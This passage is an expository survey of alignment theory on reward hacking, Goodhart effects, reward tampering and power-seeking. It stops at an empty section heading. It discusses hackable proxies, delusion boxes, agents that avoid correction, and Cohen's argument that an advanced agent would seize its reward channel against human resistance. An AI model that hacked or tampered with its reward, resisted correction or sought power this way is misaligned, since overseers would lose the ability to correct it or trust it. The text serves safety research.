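Nayebi's bound on safety violations allows for small errors in an agent's learned objectives. Designers who train an agent on a proxy reward would like a simpler guarantee that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, the one they care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no imperfect proxy offers this guarantee if the agent may choose its actions at random.

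### Two rewards that disagree about a pair of policies

Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under the true reward, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) what it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

*J*<sub>1</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>1</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>2</sub>(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if an agent can gain proxy reward and lose true reward by switching from some policy π′ to another policy π. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Even then, one reward may assign the same value to two policies when the other assigns them different values.

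Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy can also ignore some differences in value between the rooms without becoming hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic and bedroom above a clean kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

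All this assumes that the robot chooses which rooms to clean without randomness. If it can choose at random, even the proxy that counts two rooms becomes hackable. Switching from always cleaning just the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the owner's average reward from 1 to 0.5.

Two kinds of unhackable pair are of no interest. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. The main theorems concern everything else:

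- **Theorem 1.** If a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it.
- **Theorem 2.** On a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every reward has a non-trivial partner with which it is unhackable but not equivalent.

An open set here is a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own.

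### Why mixed policies make the difference

Suppose an agent acts once and has three actions. The true reward is 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the proxy reward is 3, 1 and 0. The two rewards rank the actions identically, but their rankings can differ if the agent is allowed to choose at random between actions. Always taking B scores 2 on the true reward and 1 on the proxy, while tossing a fair coin between A and C averages 1.5 on both. The coin toss is better by the proxy and worse by the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

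We can picture every mixed policy as a point in a triangle with corners A, B and C. Policies with the same true reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different amounts of reward are parallel. The proxy has its own set of parallel lines. If the two sets run in different directions, a small step from any point inside the triangle can raise one reward and lower the other. No such step exists only if the lines run in the same direction and both rewards rise the same way, which makes the two rewards equivalent. Theorem 1 needs only an open set because this argument works even in a tiny patch of the triangle.

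With only the three corners, there may be nothing in the direction where the rewards disagree. The proxy then has a lot of room for error, which shrinks quickly as the agent's choices become finer. If we keep the proxy's values for A and C at 3 and 0, the pair is unhackable for the following values of B:

| Mixes the agent may use | Safe proxy values for B |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 3 |
| Probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points | 1.875 to 2.1 |
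| Probabilities in steps of 1 percentage point | About 1.99 to 2.01 |
| Any | Exactly 2 |

A computer stores probabilities to a limited number of digits, so strictly speaking its policies always form a finite set and Theorem 2 applies. Judging by the table, though, this offers little reassurance, because the permitted error becomes negligible.

Mixing policies is less simple when an agent acts more than once, as most do. In a corridor, an agent that tosses one coin to choose between "always left" and "always right" reaches one of the ends, but an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders near the middle. The reward a policy earns is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there, not in its action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that an open set of policies always produces an open set of these visit counts, so the argument from the triangle still applies.

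Restricting the agent to good policies does not prevent this disagreement either. In the three-action example, suppose the agent may use only policies that score at least 2.7 on the proxy. Taking A 85% of the time and B otherwise scores 2.70 on the proxy and 2.85 on the true reward. Taking A 91% of the time and C otherwise scores 2.73 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second still raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward, although the loss in true reward is now only 0.12 points.

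### A correction and an extension to world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that Theorem 2 needs an extra condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. The simplest exception is a set of two policies. Any non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so two such rewards either give the same ranking or are hackable. Adding a third policy that chooses between the two by coin toss doesn't change this, because its score is always exactly halfway between theirs.

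The original proof gradually turns a reward into its opposite and stops at the first point where two policies tie. In the three-action example, we could lower the value of B from 2 to 0, where B ties with C but no ranking has reversed. When the visit counts lie on a line, however, the first tie is between all the policies, so the reward at that point is trivial. The correction is minor, and most sets of policies meet the extra condition.

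The same paper extends the analysis to agents that plan with a world model, which predicts the results of each action. Here the reward is correct but the predictions may be wrong. A world model is exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another under the model but a lower value in reality. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over directly, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof is instead based on whether some small change to a policy raises its value under the model and lowers it in reality. It shows that on any set of policies containing an open set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial. Theorem 1 on rewards follows as a special case.

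The paper finds no counterpart to Theorem 2 for finite sets. Its counterexample has two states, each with one rewarded action, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so every unexploitable pair of models is equivalent. This is more a gap in the theory than a danger, because even a completely wrong world model ranks these policies correctly.

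The more useful result concerns the size of the disagreement. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the most probability it misplaces for any state and action. A pair is ε-exploitable if the model and reality disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction. This cannot happen as long as the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

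*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For a tolerance of ε = 1, the reward from one perfect step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability is therefore safe up to a horizon of 11 steps. The algorithms in the warehouse experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100. To be guaranteed safe at that horizon, a world model could misplace only about 0.01% of the probability. δ alone can't give a better guarantee, because there are two models that reach the limit exactly, but a particular model may still be safe at much longer horizons.

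### What a misranking does and does not imply

The pair of reward functions in the three-action example is hackable, but an agent that maximises the proxy always takes A, which also maximises the true reward.

The true reward need not fall during training, either. Suppose training gradually shifts the agent's probabilities by multiplying each one by *e*<sup>*kr*</sup>, where *r* is the action's proxy reward and *k* grows over time, and then rescaling them to add up to 1. As *k* grows, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the two rewards under the agent's current probabilities. Both rewards are higher for A than for B, and higher for B than for C, so this covariance is never negative and the average true reward never falls. It could fall under another training method, which might pass through "always B" and then jump to the coin toss between A and C.

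A proxy is thus hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, however rare such pairs are. If we draw two mixed policies uniformly at random from the triangle, the proxy and the true reward rank them in opposite orders one time in nine. If the proxy value of B were 1.9 instead of 1, this would happen about one time in 90. Both proxies are hackable under Theorem 1.

Skalse and colleagues recognise most of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also point out that the definition treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and true rewards alike. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward makes a pair hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple policies with low proxy reward and high true reward are more worrying, because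 an agent could find one early in training and lead its designers to trust the proxy before the true reward declines.

Even so, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability follows from the theorem if the learned reward is not exactly right, but the three-action example shows that a hackable reward isn't necessarily unsafe to optimise. Experiments they cite also suggest this. Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

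The theorem shows that narrowing a reward to one task does not keep it from conflicting with the other things people value. On a large set of policies, a robot's reward for cleaning can avoid all such conflict only if it ranks every policy exactly as the full set of people's values does. Designers therefore cannot rely on a narrow reward alone and need other measures, such as limiting which policies the agent can reach or how hard it optimises. The definition of hacking also covers interference with the reward process itself, as long as the effects appear in the state.

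A theorem can show that optimising a proxy does harm only if it describes the optimiser. Three groups of researchers have done this in different ways.

### Attributes that a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot changes the world step by step and eventually maximizes its proxy.

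One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue but can hardly measure the well-being of the community. We can reduce this to two attributes, engagement *x* and well-being *y*, with the resource limit *x* + *y* ≤ 0 and true utility

*U* = −2<sup>−*x*</sup> − 2<sup>−*y*</sup>.

With this utility, each attribute matters more the scarcer it is. The proxy is engagement alone. If the system starts with plenty of well-being and little engagement, and wastes no resources, it passes through these states:

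| Engagement | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, then undoes its own gains, and then does damage without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds however the robot searches, as long as it keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum.

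Each condition matters in the example. If utility were *x* + *y*, the system could trade well-being for engagement forever without lowering the total. If well-being could not fall below −1, the system would stop at an engagement of 1 and a utility of −2.5, which is better than where it started. So the theorem applies to things that people cannot do without and that a system can use up almost completely. It gives no reason to expect disaster when the proxy leaves out something whose worst case is tolerable.

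The result also reverses if the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly where it was, because any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. In the example, it would also leave the system at its starting point, because all the resources are already in use.

Their other remedy is to let the person change the proxy as the robot works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in engagement before anyone reacts, and the safest course would be to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to the person's responses. The person keeps the proxy focused on whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. At the start of the example, that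 is engagement, which matters 16 times as much as well-being. At (0, 0) the two matter equally, and the person stops the robot there. This works only if the person knows what matters most at each moment and the robot does not obstruct changes to its objective. The second condition brings back the problem of correctable agents.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model but gives the robot a proxy that includes every attribute people care about. It finds conditions under which such a proxy can still be partly or fully catastrophic. In the recommendation example, a proxy of 2*x* + *y* includes both attributes, but every unit moved from well-being to engagement raises it by 1, so the system keeps moving units indefinitely. A proxy that includes everything that matters can therefore still fail if it doesn't reflect how much more each attribute matters as it becomes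 scarce.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

If optimising a proxy helps at first and hurts later, designers might try to stop in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) study when this is possible in an MDP. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people make it their target.

Their explanation is geometric, and three actions are again enough to show it. The proxy now gives 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, while the true reward gives 2, 3 and 0. An agent starts with equal probabilities and moves through the triangle in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. It reduces the probability of C to zero, which brings it to the edge between A and B, and then has to turn along that edge towards A.

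| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Always A | 3 | 2 |

Giving up C is good under both rewards. After that, the two rewards diverge, because the only way left to raise the proxy is to replace B with A.

The designers can't see the true reward, but suppose they know how far its direction could be from the proxy's. In the example, the angle between the two is 38°. As long as the agent moves within 52° of the proxy's direction, it also moves within 90° of the true reward's, so the true reward cannot fall. The agent first moves along the proxy's direction, but after the turn it moves at 71° to that direction. This exceeds 52°, so designers following the rule would stop the agent at the turn, where the true reward is 2.4.

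The guarantee depends on the bound on the angle being correct. If designers think the rewards are closer together than they are, they may carry on past the point where the true reward starts to fall. If the bound is too cautious, they may stop too early. For example, if the true reward were 3, 1 and 0, the angle would be only 22° and the best choice would be to continue to "always A", for a true reward of 3. Designers who knew only that the angle was at most 38° would stop at a true reward of 2.2.

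This makes early stopping most attractive when further optimisation could do serious harm. But designers must then measure how wrong the proxy is, which they may be unable to do for the same reason that they needed a proxy. The geometric argument also relies on an optimiser that climbs steadily. A training method that jumps between policies could skip the point where it should have stopped.

### Heavy-tailed errors and a penalty for change

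Developers of language models often limit optimisation in another way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained policy maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its outputs and the original model's, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that the reward model is fairly accurate on outputs like those it learned from, and the penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs similar to those.

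Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true utility plus an error and show that whether the hope holds depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows, and light-tailed if that chance falls at least exponentially fast.

Suppose a policy copies the original model except that, with probability 10/*t*, it picks outputs whose error exceeds *t*. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for two kinds of error.

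| Threshold *t* | Share of extreme outputs | If the chance of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*² | If the chance is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the policy gets the same gain while its penalty shrinks towards zero, because extreme outputs were not very rare in the original model. Extreme outputs were so rare under light tails that choosing them even occasionally is a large change from the original model.

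If the true utility is light-tailed and the divergence is close to zero, the policy's average true utility must be close to the original model's. So if the errors are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no penalty and no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but they prove only that all the optimisation was useless, not that it made the outputs worse.

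The conclusion reverses when the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit. The optimal policy's true utility then grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty, even though the reward model still contains errors.

Independence is a strong assumption, but it is not enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of utility. In an example from the paper, the true utility follows a standard bell curve. The error has twice that spread when the utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and meets the weaker condition, but nearly all outputs with very high proxy scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of their average utility at 0. It should be 1, because outputs with utility closer to 1 need a smaller error to reach the same score, but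 with either limit, average utility eventually stops improving.

The heavy-tail theorem is also an existence proof. It shows that useless policies with high scores exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that what happens in training depends on how the optimiser behaves. With a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence will both grow, which may allow real improvement. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Once the proxy reward is very large, an agent held to a fixed divergence gains more by making its rare extreme outputs more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones.

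"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, for heavy tails. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the base model and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which makes the example useless to an optimiser. But the search could cover only a minute part of the possible texts. Strictly, a model that reads texts of limited length can assign only finitely many scores and so cannot have heavy tails, but a few enormous scores would have much the same effect.

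Light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues (2023) found that true performance declines when developers optimise too far against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these models' errors are related to true utility, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make the outputs worse. If so, the independence assumption fails in practice, and developers cannot tell from the tails of a reward model's scores alone whether it is safe to optimise against. They would also need people to judge the outputs it scores most highly.

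## Models of reward tampering

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the example of engineers who want a robot to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon finds that turning in circles is optimal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

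The robot exploits a flawed reward: the reward process works as its designers built it, but they chose the wrong thing to reward. The car tampers with its reward. Rewarding arrival is sensible, but the car has broken the link between the reward and its real position. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that the distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better description of the task would help with the robot but not with the car, which needs a design that keeps the reward signal out of its control. ("Wireheading" is an older name for tampering, from experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains.)

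### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study agents modelled on AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent. They add a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box to run. The paper compares four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
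|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the signal to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Writes the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Writes a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Avoids relying on it |

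For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument takes a few lines. Let *P* be the agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

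*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the confidence threshold is two-thirds; if it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be this confident. The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If faking the goal takes three fewer steps than achieving it, a probability above one in eight is enough.

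The knowledge-seeking agent has nothing to gain from relying on the box, because it cannot learn about the world from observations it has written itself. This protection depends on the box running the agent's own program. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes an experiment with a different distraction, a "noisy TV" whose channel a curious agent could change. The paper classes the TV as a source of reward that the agent controls and that does nothing for its task.

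Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as designed. Such an agent could still be unsafe, because it values only knowledge and so has no reason to avoid experimenting on people.

Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code, which bears on whether an agent that only feeds itself rewards would be harmless. In a simple case, the only alternative to the agent's present code is a program that always sets the box's output to 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can then collect the maximum reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to survive. For the goal-seeking agent, they suggest that reaching safety might involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

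These results are conditional predictions about idealised agents. The first three agents will use the box if they are confident enough that they have one, and a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows its environment will not use it consistently. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. The key assumption is that the agent's utility depends on its observations after the box has altered them.

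### How a diagram shows an incentive

Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper. They use causal influence diagrams, which represent an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. It can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

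In an ordinary task, the path runs

action → state of the world → reward.

If the agent can also change the program that computes its reward, there is a second path:

action → reward function → reward.

An arrow in a diagram only means that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. For example, an agent that already receives the maximum reward everywhere has no reason to tamper.

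In one example of reward tampering, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, giving a point for each rock and subtracting one for each diamond. It is corrected if the agent passes the user. Two other tiles reverse these values, one for rocks and one for diamonds. An optimal standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

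### Judging the future by the present reward function

The remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Write *R*(*S<sub>t</sub>*; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>) for the reward in state *S<sub>t</sub>* under the function in force at time *t*. A standard agent at time *k* maximises the expected value of

Σ<sub>*t*>*k*</sub> *R*(*S<sub>t</sub>*; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>),

whereas the redesigned agent maximises the expected value of

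Σ<sub>*t*>*k*</sub> *R*(*S<sub>t</sub>*; Θ<sub>*k*</sub>).

The difference is the last subscript. When the redesigned agent considers flipping the diamond switch and then delivering a diamond, it still counts the diamond as −1, so it gains nothing by flipping the switch.

But this change alone can give the agent a reason to resist correction. If the user corrects the function tomorrow, the agent will start gathering diamonds tomorrow, which is bad by today's function. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and the switches and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if it will keep following its present function, even if that function is changed. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

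The drawback is that the agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail if other agents could read the reward function, and the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

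Another approach treats the intended reward as a fixed fact that the agent has to learn, much as the robot does in the off-switch game. The agent cannot change that fact, so under similar assumptions its only reason to influence what the user tells it is to make the information more revealing. Everitt and colleagues point out that this could still lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The problem Carey raised also applies to this approach, because an agent with a wrong model of how people express their wishes may ignore a correction.

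All these guarantees are conditional and concern incentives. They hold no matter how capable the agent is, but an agent with no incentive to alter its reward function could still damage it as a side effect.

### Tampering with the inputs

Judging plans by the current reward function does not help with the self-driving car, because its reward function is intact but the car has fed it false information. In the diagram, the path now runs from the agent's action to the relation between the world and the agent's observations, and from there to the reward. Everitt and colleagues' second grid lets the agent add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with them and walking to the goal area.

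When an agent and its reward function share a camera, tampering with the camera has a drawback, because the agent may need accurate observations to plan. Separate cameras remove this drawback and make tampering more attractive to the agent.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that avoids the problem. The function takes the agent's whole history as input and gives reward only while the agent follows that policy exactly. On the grid, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. This existence proof of safe behaviour has almost no practical use, since anyone who could write such a function could program the policy directly.

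A more useful proposal, from Bill Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still believe that there is no diamond in the goal area, in which case it gets no reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model of the environment, but argues that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply for an agent that misunderstands its surroundings, but a reward function could also misinterpret an accurate belief, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit such errors.

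### A box that displays a number

*Satisfied, Not Solving* observes that in most work on reward tampering, exploiting the reward channel is optimal and the question is whether agents find the exploit. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses about what the agent is rewarded for fit everything it has seen. On the distal hypothesis, the reward depends on the number the box displays, and so on the state of the world. On the proximal hypothesis, it depends on the number the camera reads and the computer passes on.

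The agent can tell these hypotheses apart with an experiment. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the camera and the box. Its reward then matches the number on the paper rather than the one on the box, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

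The argument rests on six assumptions, given here in order and slightly shortened.

| | Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human | Reasoning |
| 2 | When it plans under uncertainty, it probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | Reasoning |
| 3 | It probably has no large inductive bias towards the distal hypothesis and against the proximal one | Inductive bias |
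| 4 | An experiment to separate the hypotheses costs little according to both | Opportunity to test |
| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions | Power, including over people |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible | Power over people |

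The first assumption makes the agent consider the proximal hypothesis, and the third keeps it from dismissing that hypothesis in advance. The second and fourth lead it to run the experiment. The last two imply that it can probably find a way to control the number, even if people try to stop it.

The further ahead an agent plans, the stronger the inductive bias must be to prevent the experiment. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the experiment takes one step and earns nothing, and controlling the number afterwards would earn 1 per step. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead should run the experiment if it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. With a horizon of 10 steps, the threshold is about 17%, and with two steps the experiment is never worthwhile.

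Cohen accepts that some agents will not meet the assumptions. An agent that has only played simulated chess might have a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis, because a world that consists of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than one containing a computer that simulates chess. Agents with short horizons may not find the experiment worthwhile. The fifth assumption could fail if designers physically sealed the agent and its operator in a room until the end of the episode. But Cohen doubts that developers will generally accept such restrictions without a specific reason.

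The conclusion is a conditional prediction, not a theorem, and four of its six assumptions include the word "probably". If each assumption had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be about 53%. Cohen and colleagues also expect the intervention to be catastrophic, because an agent can always use more resources to make its future reward more secure. This step requires an agent that plans far ahead and keeps pursuing small gains in security. An agent that stopped after putting a piece of paper in front of the camera would be useless but need not harm anyone.

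### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner rejects the assumption that a trained agent will aim to maximise reward. He mainly considers policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network to make rewarded actions more likely. In his example, a person presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, which were probably about rubbish. Later the agent learns how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, so an agent that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press it.

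The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that the trained agent will seek reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't show this either, because their conditions require far more exploration than an agent in the real world could survive. Turner grants that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI. He can therefore accept Ring and Orseau's result while denying that it applies to trained agents.

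Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without pursuing reward. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, work out what produces it and do that. It would behave this way whether or not it valued reward for its own sake. Cohen adds that once an agent has learned this strategy, it would at least consider using it elsewhere and would find that it works there too.

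This shows that a broadly capable agent must be able to pursue reward, which does limit Turner's argument. It doesn't show whether the agent would choose the reward or the task if it could have only one. In the games the two coincide, so success there fits either motive. The agent's choice would depend on how its training generalises, a question the third assumption settles by supposing no large bias.

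Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent would form other goals before it had any notion of reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

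Even if Turner is right about what agents value, they may have another reason to tamper. His essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. The rock-gathering agent that avoids the user behaves similarly, although it has no incentive to raise its reward by changing the function.

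## The charge that the models assume their conclusions

Cohen and colleagues' magic box argument assumes that the agent has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis. A critic could say that this assumes the conclusion, since an agent with such a bias would never run the experiment with the piece of paper. People say much the same about other models in this field, arguing that the agent misbehaves because the modeller built it to.

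This charge can mean any of four things, which need different answers:

- The conclusion is already contained in a definition.
- The modeller picked the assumptions because they produce the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on an idealisation that no real system meets.
- People apply a result about an imaginary world to the real one without checking that it fits.

### A theorem that needed its own answer

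Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking contains a clear case of a conclusion hidden in a definition. After he published an early version of the results in 2019, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with his interpretation. He explained the problem in a blog post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

The post starts with an example from Shah. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third, and you can still attend college after trade school. If each career is equally likely to be the best one, you should go straight to college two-thirds of the time. But trade school gives you more POWER, because all three careers are open from there. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, POWER is ¾ at trade school and ⅔ at college. The option with more POWER is therefore not always the one more likely to be optimal, so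 a theorem that connects POWER with optimal choices is not trivial.

Turner's early theorem divided the POWER of a position among the paths that lead from it. A path's share is the probability that it is optimal, multiplied by the average reward it brings when it is. At trade school, the two college careers together contribute ⅔ × ¾ = ½, and the third career contributes ⅓ × ¾ = ¼. According to a comment under the post, if one set of paths contributes 2*K* times as much POWER as another, it is at least *K* times as likely to be optimal. Here *K* is 1, so the college careers are at least as likely to be optimal as the third. But to calculate the ½, we already had to know that they are twice as likely, which is more than the theorem tells us.

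Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological". He knew of no error in the proofs, but he softened the language of his earlier post. He still claimed that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man and delay the end of a tic-tac-toe game, but only if they hardly discount the future. The original title described seeking power as "provably" instrumentally convergent, and the title of a rewrite a year later used "often" instead.

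*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* avoids the circularity by starting from the premise that the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another. Anyone with a map of the environment can check this premise without knowing which policies are optimal.

A weaker form of the complaint still applies. POWER is by definition the ability to achieve a range of goals, so Thorstad finds it unsurprising that agents would seek it. The result sounds alarming when people take "power" to mean control over others, which is not part of the definition.

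### Assuming a can opener

In *Chameleons*, the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2020) criticises how economists use theoretical models. He begins with a joke about an engineer, a physicist and an economist who are shipwrecked with tins of soup. The engineer suggests throwing the tins at rocks, the physicist suggests heating them until they burst, and the economist suggests assuming that they have a can opener.

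Pfleiderer argues that theorists can start from a result and work out what they would have to assume to get it, much as empirical researchers can improperly pick only the data that support the result they want. A reasonably skilled modeller can produce a wide range of results this way, so we learn very little about the world from the mere existence of a model that supports a claim. The same is true in alignment theory, where any sequence of actions is optimal under some reward function.

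Pfleiderer does not think working backwards is wrong in itself. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller worked out the assumptions under which a firm's mix of debt and equity does not matter. This was useful because it also showed what could make the mix matter. Similarly, a modeller who sets out to make an agent disable its off switch, and says so, gives engineers a list of conditions to avoid.

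### Smooth planes and skill loss

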